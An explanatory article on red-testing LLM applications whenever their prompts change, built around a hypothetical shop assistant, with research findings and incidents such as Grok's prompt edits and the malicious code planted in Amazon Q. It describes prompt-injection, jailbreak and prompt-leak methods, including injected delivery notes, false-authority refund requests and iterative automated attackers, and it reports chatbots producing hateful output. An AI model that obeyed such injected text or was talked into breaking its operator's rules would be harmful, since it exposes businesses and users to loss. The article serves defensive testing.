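# Red teaming LLM applications during development: catching risky prompt changes before release

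## How LLM applications are built, changed and attacked

A large language model (LLM) writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) and adding it to the text so far, until the answer is complete. Companies build products by combining a model with ordinary software and written instructions. A bank's help desk and a program that summarises contracts may run on the same model and differ mainly in their instructions. Because the instructions are in plain language, a developer can change the product by editing a sentence. The same edit can make the product easier to misuse, so some teams now run automated attacks on their own applications whenever the instructions change.

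A hypothetical online shop has a support assistant on its website. The developer has written a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before anything the user writes. It tells the model to be polite and to help with orders. It also contains a refund rule, which allows refunds only within 30 days of delivery, and an internal discount code, which staff give out to settle serious complaints. The assistant must not reveal the code. It can look up orders in the shop's database.

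### What the model receives in one request

A customer's question never travels to the model alone. The application joins it to several other pieces of text and sends the whole.

| Part of the request | Who writes it | In the shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer | Tone, the refund rule, the discount code |
| Tool descriptions | The developer, or whoever supplies the tool | A note that the order lookup takes an order number and returns the order's record |
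| User message | Anyone who opens the chat | A question about a late parcel |
| Retrieved documents and tool results | Often outsiders | The delivery policy; an order record, including the note the customer typed at checkout |

*An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, by the security consultancy NVISO, describes tools as functions in the application's own code that the model can choose to call. The model knows of them only through their descriptions, and a programmer who rewords a description is in effect editing the system prompt. According to *Define tools*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, the API builds one system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool configuration and any system prompt the developer supplies. The template on that page puts the tool definitions before the developer's own text. OpenAI documents a comparable format, in which a single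 "developer message" carries both instructions and tool descriptions.

Older software keeps instructions and data apart. A website can send a database its command and the visitor's input separately, so that the database never runs the input as a command. An LLM has no such separation. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that the model has no category for "data" or "instruction" and only predicts the next token, which makes it "inherently confusable". IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* attributes the weakness to format, since the system prompt and the user's input are both strings of ordinary language and the model cannot tell them apart by type.

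Model makers try to train models to make the missing distinction. They label each part of the request with a role and teach the model an order of priority called the instruction hierarchy. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, which ranks system above developer, developer above user, and user above tool. (OpenAI reserves "system" for its own rules, so the shop's system prompt would sit at the developer level.) Starting from the top, each role's instructions narrow the set of acceptable answers, and the model should ignore any lower-ranked instruction that would leave no acceptable answer.

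The model does not always ignore it. After training on such conflicts, a version of GPT-5-Mini kept to the hierarchy in 94.1% of cases on average across 16 benchmarks, up from 84.1%. Against human attackers who adapted their attempts to the model, the figure rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so more than one attempt in ten still worked. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer a reason for such failures. They built probes that identify, from the model's internal state, which role it assigns to a passage, and found that the role depends more on how the text sounds than on its label. The model therefore treats a command on a web page as the user's if it sounds like something a user would write. The degree of this confusion, measured before the model began its answer, predicted whether an attack would succeed.

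### Prompt injection, jailbreak and prompt leak

Prompt injection is text from a user or a document that the model follows as if it were the developer's instruction. Suppose a customer of the shop types into the delivery note at checkout that all replies about this order should rhyme. A week later she asks where her parcel is, the assistant fetches the order record, and its answer rhymes. She has changed the assistant's behavior through a field that the developer thought of as data. David C gives a more harmful example, in which a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. Security specialists call this kind of injection indirect, because the attacker needs no access to the application. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in the risk list of the nonprofit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), adds that the text can be invisible to people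 as long as the model processes it.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to break the safety rules its maker trained into it. For example, a model might refuse to write an insulting joke about a user's boss, but write it when the user asks for a scene in which a comedian tells that joke.

Sources disagree on whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. OWASP classes it as one (quoted in FireTail's *Prompt Injection*, 2025), while *LLM red teaming*, a guide by the testing-tool maker Promptfoo, treats the two as different attacks. For a developer, the useful distinction is whether an attack breaks the model maker's rules or the application's own. The model's maker has presumably trained the model not to write abuse and tested that it doesn't. The maker doesn't know about the shop's 30-day rule, so only the shop will check whether that rule holds.

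A prompt leak happens when an application reveals its system prompt, or something written in it, to a user. For example, a customer asks the shop's assistant what offers it knows about, and the reply includes the staff discount code. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) treats injection, jailbreaks and extraction of the system prompt as failures of one instruction hierarchy, but only when the resulting behaviour conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. This excludes some leaks, because a reply that reveals the code breaks no instruction if the developer forgot to tell the model that the code is private.

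OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* states that developers should not treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control, and should keep passwords and similar data in systems the model cannot read. By this standard, the shop's developer made a design mistake by putting the discount code in the prompt. The refund rule is harder to move because the assistant needs it to answer questions about refunds, but the check that releases money can and should be in ordinary code. OWASP gives a similar example of a leaked internal rule, in which a banking chatbot's prompt states the daily transaction limit. Attackers can also work out many such rules without seeing the exact wording, by sending messages and watching the replies.

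The current edition of the list, which OWASP (2026) published in August, widens the leak entry to "Hidden Context Exposure", which also covers tool descriptions and retrieved text. Prompt injection stays first, but that ranking rests more on judgement than on counted attacks. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, reports that a vote of practitioners carried three-quarters of the weight and a collection of 7,714 public incidents carried the rest. It adds that the incidents alone would have put prompt injection outside the top ten. OWASP attributes this to defenders working hardest on this risk, so that fewer clean cases reach the public databases. That may be right, but poor reporting could also produce a low count.

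### Red teaming, from war game to automated test

Red teaming, or attacking one's own side to find its weaknesses, is much older than computing. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" in the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the formal term "red team" to the US military of the 1960s, where the red side modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour. The National Security Agency applied the idea to classified computer systems in the 1980s. These red teams were groups of people who could question the plan itself and the assumptions behind it.

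Red teaming took on a narrower meaning as the term moved into AI. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that for generative AI it increasingly means provoking a model into undesired or incorrect output. In 2023 this was still largely done at in-person events, and the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. The work has since become more automated and quantitative. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe that red teaming used to yield qualitative information, such as examples of what can go wrong, but teams now increasingly use it to produce rates. Promptfoo describes running thousands of probes, either for a one-off report or as an ongoing part of development.

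A red-team test, in this newer sense, is an automated attack on the application together with a rule for deciding whether the attack succeeded. Majumdar and colleagues regard the narrowing as a loss. In the shop's case, a person with a broad brief might ask why the system prompt contains a discount code at all, while automated attacks can only test whether the application reveals it.

Automation makes red teaming easier to repeat. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) holds that red teaming has to be cyclical, especially when the application undergoes "a structural revision". One sentence added to a prompt would hardly count as structural. The chat platform Discord went further with its assistant Clyde and required an evaluation for every change to a prompt or workflow, however small. This account comes from Promptfoo, which supplied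 the tool Discord used and is describing its own customer.

### How a change reaches customers

Software teams keep their files under version control, using a program such as Git to store every past state of the files and record who changed what. To make a change, a developer edits a separate copy and then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the edit into the shared version. Colleagues read the proposal and accept it or send it back. Many teams also practise continuous integration (CI), in which a server automatically builds and tests every change when the developer submits it. The tests include regression tests, which repeat old checks to make sure that what worked before the change still works.

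A regression test for ordinary code can require an exact result. For example, the test for the shop's postage function enters a two-kilogram parcel and checks that the price is £4.95. The function returns the same price for that parcel every time, so any other result means that somebody broke something.

Now the shop's customers complain that the assistant is long-winded. The developer adds a line to the system prompt: "Answer briefly and resolve the issue as fast as possible." The pull request shows one new sentence, which doesn't mention refunds or discount codes. The postage test passes, as it would have whatever the sentence said. A colleague finds the change sensible and approves it.

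Suppose the developer had tried to protect the refund rule in the same strict way. The test asks for a refund on an order that arrived 45 days ago and expects the reply "Sorry, we can only refund orders within 30 days of delivery." The model writes "Unfortunately, the 30-day refund period for this order has ended." This answer is correct, but the test fails because the wording is different. Wording varies because the model computes a probability for each possible next token, and applications commonly draw from those probabilities at random instead of always taking the most likely token. The new line also asks for shorter answers, which puts every stored reply out of date at once. If tests fail on harmless rewordings, the developer will soon stop reading the failures.

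The test therefore has to check the meaning of the answer, such as whether it grants the refund. It also has to run more than once, because identical inputs can produce different outputs, as NVISO points out, and an attack that has failed several times may succeed on the next try.

### Attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. The judge can be a fixed rule, a classifier or a second model. If the shop sends 200 attempts to get a refund after the 30 days and the judge finds that the assistant agreed in 6 of them, the rate is 3%.

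The attack success rate can mislead because the judge makes mistakes, and in a small run one mistake can change the rate substantially. NVISO attacked a deliberately vulnerable chatbot and reported that 93.33% of its tests passed. A manual check then found one successful attack that the judging model had missed, which lowered the pass rate to 86.66%. A change of 6.67 points from a single case implies a run of 15 tests, so the correction doubled the measured attack success rate from one in 15 to two in 15.

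An attack's success rate also depends on how attempts are counted. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a published comparison that gave one attack method a success rate of 89% and a rival 31%. The first method drew 392 answers for each harmful request and needed only one of them to succeed, whereas the rival got a single answer. Even an attack that works once in a hundred tries has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392. The two kinds of rate can't be compared directly, but neither way of counting is wrong. A shop that lets visitors try as often as they like may well care more about the chance of at least one success.

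Chouldechova and colleagues also distinguish the observed success rate from what it estimates, the underlying probability that a given kind of attack succeeds against a given system. They list the system prompt among the settings that define the system, along with the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. Editing the system prompt therefore creates a new system with its own success probability, and last month's figure does not apply to it. A security regression is a rise in this probability caused by a change. To check for one, the shop's developer has to run the same attacks against the prompt with and without the new line, using the same number of tries and the same judge each time.

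## Prompt changes and what makes one risky

The shop can compare attack success rates before and after a change only if somebody notices the change. Version control makes changes to ordinary code easy to notice, but the text that steers a model can also change in places where the shop keeps no record, and sometimes without anyone at the shop touching it.

### What counts as a prompt change

*Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a collection of 57,500 prompts from public code on GitHub, notes that research on prompts still lacks common terminology. A team therefore has to decide for itself what counts as a prompt change, and its definition should cover more than the system prompt. A prompt change is an edit to any text or setting that steers the model in an application, including the examples, the tool descriptions and the choice of model.

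To check an edit against this definition, a developer can build the complete request for the same customer message with the old and new versions of the application. If the instructions, tool descriptions or settings differ, the edit was a prompt change, whichever file it was in.

Rewording a tool description counts as a prompt change. Suppose the description of a shop's order lookup ends with the words "for the customer who is logged in", and a programmer deletes them as redundant. She may think she has only tidied up documentation, but the model has only the description to go by, and it may now look up an order for anyone who types in a number. The lookup's own code should still refuse such requests, but the programmer has removed one of the two safeguards.

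Retrieved documents are harder to classify. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour et al., 2024) reproduces a prompt from an open-source project that asks the model to pick a link from a reputable website. At run time, the program inserts the user's question and a list of search results. An edit to the fixed wording is a prompt change, but a new search result is not, because outsiders write those pages and no team could retest for each one. The shop's delivery policy is also retrieved, but the shop writes it and expects the assistant to follow it. A new sentence there about waiving the 30-day limit could change refunds just as a line in the system prompt would. It makes sense to treat a document as part of the prompt if the team writes it to steer answers, and as input if it comes from outside.

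Read strictly, the definition excludes silent model updates, in which the provider replaces the model behind an unchanged name. The shop's files and requests stay the same, but the attack success rate measured on the old model no longer applies. Tests that run only when a developer submits an edit will miss this change, so the shop also has to run them on a schedule.

A prompt edited in a web dashboard fully fits the definition. Suppose the shop keeps its system prompt in a dashboard so that the marketing manager can change the wording without asking a programmer. Her edit reaches customers at once, but it isn't recorded in the repository and doesn't trigger tests on the CI server. The shop has to either make the dashboard trigger the tests or move the prompt into version control.

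Settings and ordinary code can also change what the model does, even when the instructions stay the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a March 2026 case of each in the company's coding assistant. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it answers, and users soon complained that the assistant felt less intelligent. On March 26, it released code meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept deleting it at every later turn, and the assistant became forgetful. Human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests all missed the bug. Comparing complete requests could have exposed it, but only in a long conversation that had sat idle for more than an hour.

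### How developers edit their prompts

To study how prompts change in practice, Tafreshipour and colleagues started with an existing dataset of 61,448 prompts from 20,598 Python projects on GitHub. After removing fragments and prompts in other languages, they kept projects with at least 50 stars (users' bookmarks), 10 contributors and six months of active development. They followed each prompt through its project's history up to August 2024 and found 1,262 changed prompts in 243 repositories. Two of the researchers labelled the edits by hand, recording 1,463 changes because many prompts had changed in more than one way.

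| Kind of change | Share | What it could look like in the shop's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 30.1% | A new line asks for brief answers |
| Modification | 25.5% | The refund period goes from 30 days to 14 |
| Rephrasing | 17.4% | "Be polite" becomes "Use a courteous tone" |
| Removal | 8.8% | The line about refunds disappears |
| Formatting | 7.9% | The rules become a bulleted list |
| Correction | 4.9% | The developer fixes a spelling mistake |
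| Generalization | 2.3% | "30 days" becomes a blank that the program fills in |
| Restructuring | 2.0% | The refund rule moves to the top |
| Unclear | 1.1% | |

Additions outnumber removals by more than three to one, so prompts tend to grow. Among the additions, modifications and removals, 60.4% affected what Tafreshipour and colleagues call considerations, meaning specific instructions and constraints on how the model does its task. The shop's refund rule and its ban on revealing the discount code are both considerations. Developers rarely changed the model's role or basic task. Nearly a third of all changes were rephrasings, corrections, formatting or reordering, which reviewers will be tempted to approve without a test because they are supposed to leave the meaning alone.

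The developers rarely explained their changes. Of 931 commit messages (the notes that developers attach to their edits), 204 (21.9%) mentioned the prompt. Most of these were as vague as "Update prompts", and only 62, about one in 15 of the total, gave any detail. Tafreshipour and colleagues sorted those 62 by purpose into seven categories, none of which was about security. Forty were changes specific to the application's task, and seven were spelling or grammar fixes. Some edits may have had a security purpose that nobody wrote down, but a colleague couldn't tell that from the commit history.

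Some edits made the prompt contradict itself. Tafreshipour and colleagues had a language model compare the old and new versions, and it flagged 205 changes as possibly inconsistent. Two of the researchers checked these and confirmed only 15. In eight, instructions conflicted directly. For example, one prompt specified chapters of "a meaningful length and not short" and later added "Keep it short!" Four others had structural faults, such as a misplaced end-of-instructions tag. In the remaining three, the wording no longer matched the expected format.

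A contradiction about chapter length is only a nuisance. A more serious one would arise if the shop's prompt included both "never make exceptions to the refund rule" and "do whatever it takes to keep the customer happy". The model might follow either instruction, and a customer could argue for the second.

The figure of 15 is best read as a minimum, because the researchers checked only what the language model had flagged. A language model also picked out the commit messages that mentioned prompts, so the 21.9% includes its mistakes. The finding that 59.7% of the commits with prompt changes added features is less reliable still, because the commits were classified automatically and the researchers put the accuracy of the best existing methods for this at 51%. The hand labelling also left room for judgement, as the two researchers' labels overlapped by an average of 65% on a sample of 65 changes.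 All the projects were open-source and written in Python, and companies may manage their private prompts more carefully.

### How rarely anyone tests them

Tafreshipour and colleagues also checked whether the edits had worked, by searching 101 projects with documented prompt changes for test cases or example inputs that they could run before and after the edit. They found usable ones in seven. In four, the model's answers changed as the developer intended. In two they didn't change, and in one the model added content the developer had not asked for. Seven projects are far too few to estimate how often edits fail. The lack of usable tests in the other 94 is more informative, though some of those projects may have had tests that the researchers could not run without the original database or user input.

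Testing may have improved since 2024, but security testing still lags. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) examined the test files of AI agents, which are applications where the model takes actions as well as answering. Conventional regression tests still dominate, and tests for attacks through untrusted text or for actions beyond an agent's permitted limits are "much less systematic". In one of the better examples, a project tests that its program starts each prompt with a fixed header and keeps the system text, file contents and user text in a set order. Such a test takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it doesn't run the model, so it can't show whether the model will follow the prompt.

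Often there is no second person to catch a mistake. Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects*, collected 12,110 files of standing instructions for Cursor, an AI code editor. Only one person had ever worked on 95.8% of the files, although just 68.5% of the repositories had a single maintainer. Only 32.7% of the files had changed after their creation. Most of the projects were small, and the files guide a programmer's own assistant rather than a product with customers, so a bank's developers may well behave differently.

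### When the provider changes the model

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, studied what happens when the prompt stays the same and the model changes. They wrote four prompts for labeling online comments and GitHub discussions as toxic or non-toxic, ran them on five OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family, and compared each prompt's accuracy across all ten pairs of older and newer models. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the comparisons, and most of the falls exceeded five percentage points.

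Only one of the ten pairs was a silent update. Developers who requested "gpt-3.5-turbo" first received a version from March 2023 and later one from June. On the online comments, the accuracy of the simplest prompt fell from 76.7% to 67.1%, while a prompt with two worked examples improved from 73.3% to 77.4%. (The paper's text gives this gain as 5.1%, but its table implies 4.1 points.) On the GitHub discussions, the two-example prompt fell from 81.6% to 77.6%. The same update therefore helped some applications and harmed others, and looking only at average performance would have obscured both effects.

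Average scores also don't show which answers went wrong. In the GitHub data, 90% of the newly wrong answers concerned toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the total. The older model had caught these discussions, and the newer one let them through. A moderation filter is meant to catch toxic discussions, so an overall accuracy score would understate the damage.

The models are long obsolete and the task was moderation rather than resistance to attack, so the percentages don't apply to present systems, but how providers update models still matters. A developer can avoid silent updates by requesting a dated version of a model, but only until the provider withdraws it. When Ma and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had scheduled four of the five models they studied for withdrawal in 2024. After a withdrawal, the developer has to pick another model, which is a prompt change under any reading of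 the definition.

### Edits that went wrong

Claude Code's system prompt once had an instruction similar to the shop's line about brief answers. Before releasing Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026, Anthropic added length limits to the prompt to make the model less wordy. One of them was "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words". Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions, and Anthropic released the line with the model. After users complained about quality, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

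This was a loss of quality, and Anthropic reported no effect on security. It is still relevant because the company tested the edit for weeks without measuring what got worse. Anthropic also attributes the harm to the line "in combination with other prompt changes", so testing the line alone might have missed it too. The company has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

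Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, had more serious failures in 2025. In February, users found that its prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". In May, Grok began to bring up theories of "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI blamed an unauthorised modification and admitted that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. The company promised further checks. It also started publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub and announced a round-the-clock monitoring team, according to the statement quoted by VentureBeat.

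Less than two months later, Grok was praising Hitler. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to code upstream of the bot added outdated instructions to its prompt on the night of July 7. They stayed live for 16 hours. xAI then experimented with the instructions and named three lines as the cause. These were instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

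All three lines concern tone, but xAI says they made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread, including posts with hate speech, when it should have refused. Users' posts could therefore influence whether Grok followed the developer's rules. Prompt injection exploits the same weakness, so the July failure is the closest of these cases to a security regression, even if many of the people posting did not intend an attack.

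Outsiders can't fully check xAI's explanation. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to a different edit from the weekend of July 4, when xAI updated Grok's public instructions to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The antisemitic posts also came after that edit. Software developer Simon Willison noticed that the sentence xAI quoted about not being afraid to offend does not appear in the history of its published prompts. Anyone relying on that history would have missed the change xAI blamed.

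The third kind of incident begins with an attacker. Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant that Amazon offers as an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the extension's build system had a GitHub access token with inappropriate permissions. An attacker used the token to put malicious code into the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0. The code reached users, but a syntax error kept it from running. AWS revoked the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

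AWS calls what the attacker added "code" and doesn't mention a prompt. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-8217*, a copy of the entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, adds that the code was designed to call the assistant's command-line version. If the call had worked, the attacker would have been telling an AI agent what to do on the user's computer. AWS says the syntax error in the attacker's code prevented any harm to customers.

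Automated red teaming would help most with edits like Anthropic's, where the developer means well and wants to know about side effects. It protects less against someone who bypasses the process, as in the Grok case of May 2025. An attacker with permission to change the repository could change the tests along with the prompt. The shop needs ordinary controls for those cases, covering who can edit the prompt and who must approve it.

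### Experiments on wording

Incidents show that an edit can do harm, but not how much the wording of a system prompt matters in general. For that, someone has to change the wording and keep everything else the same. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, did this with AI email assistants that decide on their own whether to follow the links in a message. The test set had 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing, meaning messages that try to trick the recipient into giving away a password or similar. Eleven models judged every email under ten different system prompts, which makes 220,000 judgements. Six of the prompts differed in the general attitude they asked for. The averages across the models were:

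| Attitude in the system prompt | Phishing emails let through | Legitimate emails blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balanced | 30% | 30% |
| Trust the context | 37% | 32% |
| Helpful | 40% | 36% |
| Minimal instruction only | 43% | 23% |
| Efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

GPT-4o-mini let through under 1% of the phishing emails with one prompt and 97% with another. Few developers would replace a whole prompt like that, so these extremes overstate the effect of an ordinary edit. The last two rows are the most useful comparison for the shop. The efficiency prompt described an executive assistant whose main concern was to avoid delays. With that prompt, the models let through 12 percentage points more phishing than with the minimal instruction, and also blocked slightly more legitimate mail. On average, they had become worse at telling the two kinds of email apart, not just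 more lenient.

Litvak also found that security instructions can interfere with each other. With neutral wording throughout, Gemini 3 Flash caught 52.8% of the phishing emails. A security-focused system prompt raised this to 98.5%, but detection fell to 85.7% when the request attached to each email also used security wording. A developer who tested either wording alone would have seen an improvement, and would probably have expected the two together to do at least as well.

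A precise rule can also fail because an attacker can satisfy it. Litvak wrote prompts that told the models to check whether the sender's domain matched the domain of the link. GPT-4o-mini's detection rate rose from an average of 32.8% under the six general prompts to 93.7%, but it was only 30.1% on a subset of emails where the attacker had registered one domain and used it for both the sender and the link. The models followed the rule correctly, but those emails passed the check. A line in the shop's prompt that allows late refunds only for customers who mention a hospital stay would have the same flaw, since any customer who learned of the rule could mention one.

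Some models that were already good at detecting phishing got worse under these narrow rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from catching 94.6% of phishing emails to 75.4%. Litvak attributes this to the rule crowding out the model's broader judgement. That may be part of it, but Haiku had also blocked 81.2% of legitimate emails under the general prompts. A model that blocks most emails will catch most phishing, so some of the drop must come from Haiku blocking less mail of every kind.

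The experiment is limited because a single researcher ran it and a language model wrote the emails. It also measures whether models spot messages meant to fool people, which is a different skill from resisting text meant to take over the model. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) did test prompt injection, and its attacks on AI coding editors succeeded 17 to 19 times out of 20 however the programmer's request was worded. Attacks that nearly always work leave little room for wording to make a difference, and the study varied the user's message rather than the system prompt. The two results are therefore compatible, but the shop can't use Litvak's numbers to estimate how far one new line would raise its own attack success rate.

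Grok provides some evidence, from a product in use, that one short instruction about attitude can change many of a model's answers. The New York Times asked it the same kinds of political questions while xAI revised its instructions, and by July 11, 2025 the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions. The Decoder, which reported the results, attributes most of the changes to short edits, such as an instruction to be politically incorrect. The shift was in political slant, which is not a security property.

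### Sorting edits by what they touch

The number of changed words is a poor guide to risk. A better starting point is what the edit touches, because this determines what an attacker could gain if it goes wrong. For the shop's assistant, a classification could look like this:

| What the edit touches | Example | What could go wrong | Starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions: what the assistant may grant or do | "Refunds within 30 days" becomes "normally within 30 days" | Customers talk the assistant into late refunds | High |
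| Secrets: anything a user must not see | The developer shortens the line that forbids revealing the discount code | The code appears in an answer | High as long as the code is in the prompt |
| Tools: what the model can call, and how the prompt describes it | A new tool issues refunds directly | A customer's delivery note sets off a payment | High if the tool can spend money, alter records or return private data; otherwise medium |
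| Tone: style, length and personality | "Answer briefly" | The assistant leaves out a condition or gives in to a pushy customer | Medium |

The levels are a judgement about possible damage, and no experiment has established them. They also depend on the rest of the application. If ordinary code checks the delivery date before releasing money, a weakened refund rule leads to false promises rather than lost money, and the shop can lower the level.

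Tone changes get a medium risk rating because most could do only small damage, but it is hard to predict which ones will do more. An instruction about style applies to every answer, including the ones where the assistant should refuse. The Grok failure of July 2025 is the best argument against rating tone changes lowest and skipping the tests, as many teams would, since xAI traced it to lines about tone and engagement.

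An edit that touches several parts of the prompt should get the highest risk level among them. Switching to another model affects everything, so it gets the highest level. Corrections and reformatting take the level of the text they alter. Fixing a typo in the greeting is harmless, but moving a line break in the refund rule could separate an exception from its condition.

The new line in the shop's prompt shows why someone has to read an edit for its meaning. A program that searched for words such as "refund" or "code" would let "Answer briefly and resolve the issue as fast as possible" pass, because the line contains none of them. The first half is about tone, but the second half gives the assistant a goal, and when a customer is angry about a refused refund, the fastest way to resolve the issue is to grant it. The line therefore affects permissions, and the shop should rate it as high risk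 and attack the refund rule before releasing it.

The developer could also split the line into two pull requests, making it easier to trace a bad result to one half. Anthropic's experience with Claude Code suggests testing the combined prompt as well, because some lines may cause problems only in combination.

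## Red-team tests for an application

Before the shop's developer can attack the refund rule, someone has to decide what would count as breaking it. A red-team test specifies this forbidden outcome, along with the attack, how it reaches the model, the configuration under attack and the judge.

| Part of the test | For the shop's refund rule |
|---|---|
| Forbidden outcome | The assistant grants or promises a refund on an order delivered more than 30 days ago |
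| Attack input | A customer falsely claims that another employee has already approved the refund |
| Delivery | A single chat message |
| Configuration | The system prompt with the new line, the tool descriptions, a dated version of the model, its temperature, and a test database with an order delivered 45 days ago |
| Judge | A second model that reads the answer and decides whether it grants or promises the refund |

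The forbidden outcome has to be visible in the answer or in the application's records. A description like "The assistant is too generous" leaves the judge to guess what counts. The team should also decide in advance how to judge borderline cases, such as an assistant that offers store credit or says it will ask a manager, because people who decide after seeing the results, with a release waiting, will tend to favour the release.

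An attack input combines a goal with an approach. Promptfoo recommends starting from a list of malicious intents and wrapping each in a prompt that tries to exploit the application. The shop can test its one goal, a late refund, with false authority, a sad story or an invented policy. If only one of these works, the developer learns which kind of manipulation the application is vulnerable to.

A single message is the easiest way to deliver an attack, but a real customer can keep arguing. The line about resolving the issue as fast as possible will probably do more harm at the fifth angry message than at the first. To test this, the developer needs a second model that plays the customer, reads each answer and writes the next message. In a planted-document test, the attack is in the delivery note, and the customer's message is an innocent question about a parcel. Pasting the note into the chat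 would be a different test, because the model receives the note and the customer's message in different roles.

The planted note works only if the test runs the whole application, including the order lookup. Promptfoo lists indirect prompt injection and misuse of tools among the weaknesses that appear only after a developer connects the model to an application. It advises testing end to end in an environment close to production. The shop should use a copy of its database so that a successful attack doesn't pay out real money.

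### What each kind of judge misses

Every kind of judge misses some successful attacks and counts some failed ones as successes.

| Judge | How it decides | What it misses | What it wrongly counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| String check | Searches the answer for a fixed text or pattern | The same promise in other words or another language | A refusal that quotes the forbidden phrase |
| Tool-call check | Reads the record of which tools the model called, and with what values | A promise that the assistant makes only in words | A call that ordinary code then blocked, if the team cares only about money lost |
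| Classifier | Applies categories learned from labelled examples | Breaches of rules that were not in the examples | Harmless answers that resemble the bad examples |
| LLM judge | Reads the answer against a written rule | Breaches that the rule describes badly or that the model misreads | Answers that sound compliant but give nothing away |

String checks are fast and give the same result every time. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, considers them highly suitable for automation when the test looks for a refusal or a banned keyword, and less suitable for nuanced content. Refusals are a particularly unreliable signal because an answer can open with an apology and then grant the refund, and a check that looks for the apology will record a pass.

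If the shop later gives its assistant a tool that issues refunds, the best judge for that tool is a tool-call check, which shows whether the model called the tool for the 45-day-old order. The check would miss an assistant that tells the customer "your refund is on its way" without calling any tool, so the shop would still need a judge for the assistant's replies.

A ready-made classifier is a poor fit for the shop because such classifiers usually look for general harms, like hate speech or instructions for crimes, rather than late refunds. The shop could train its own classifier, but it would first have to label many examples of good and bad refund answers.

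An LLM judge needs only a plain-language statement of the 30-day rule, so it is the obvious choice here. But Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, warn that such judges can invent facts, overestimate severity, or score a hedged and partial answer as a complete success. Their software lets a person overrule the judge and then recalculates the totals.

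To measure how much the choice of judge matters, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, gave three models the same instructions and asked them whether each of 365 stored replies was a successful attack. All three agreed on 80% of the replies, but on only 61% of 33 replies from Grok 4.1 Fast. Adding up the paper's table of disagreements gives 237 successes according to Qwen3-8B, 223 according to Mistral Small and 189 according to GPT-4. Replacing Qwen with GPT-4 would lower the measured attack success rate from 65% to 52% for the same replies, so the shop has to keep the same judge when it compares two versions of a prompt.

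### Stored attacks and new ones

With a fixed set of attacks, the shop can run the same test before and after an edit. But Zhou notes that fixed sets tend to become outdated as models and their uses change. Developers also learn what is in the set, and may adjust the prompt until those attacks fail while close variants still work.

The alternative to a fixed list is to have a model write new attacks for every run. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker model trained for this. In one experiment, the researchers removed the human-written attacks from test environments and had the model write its own. In another, the attacker worked through ten data-theft scenarios against a coding agent, choosing which scenario to try next and using lessons from earlier attempts, which a fixed list can't do.

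Attacks succeed far more often when the attacker can revise them and try again. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revises its attacks after each failure. Against agents working with customer-management software, about 37% of its attacks succeeded at the first attempt, over 85% within three rounds of revision, and nearly all after ten. Trying each attack only once would have measured only the 37% success rate.

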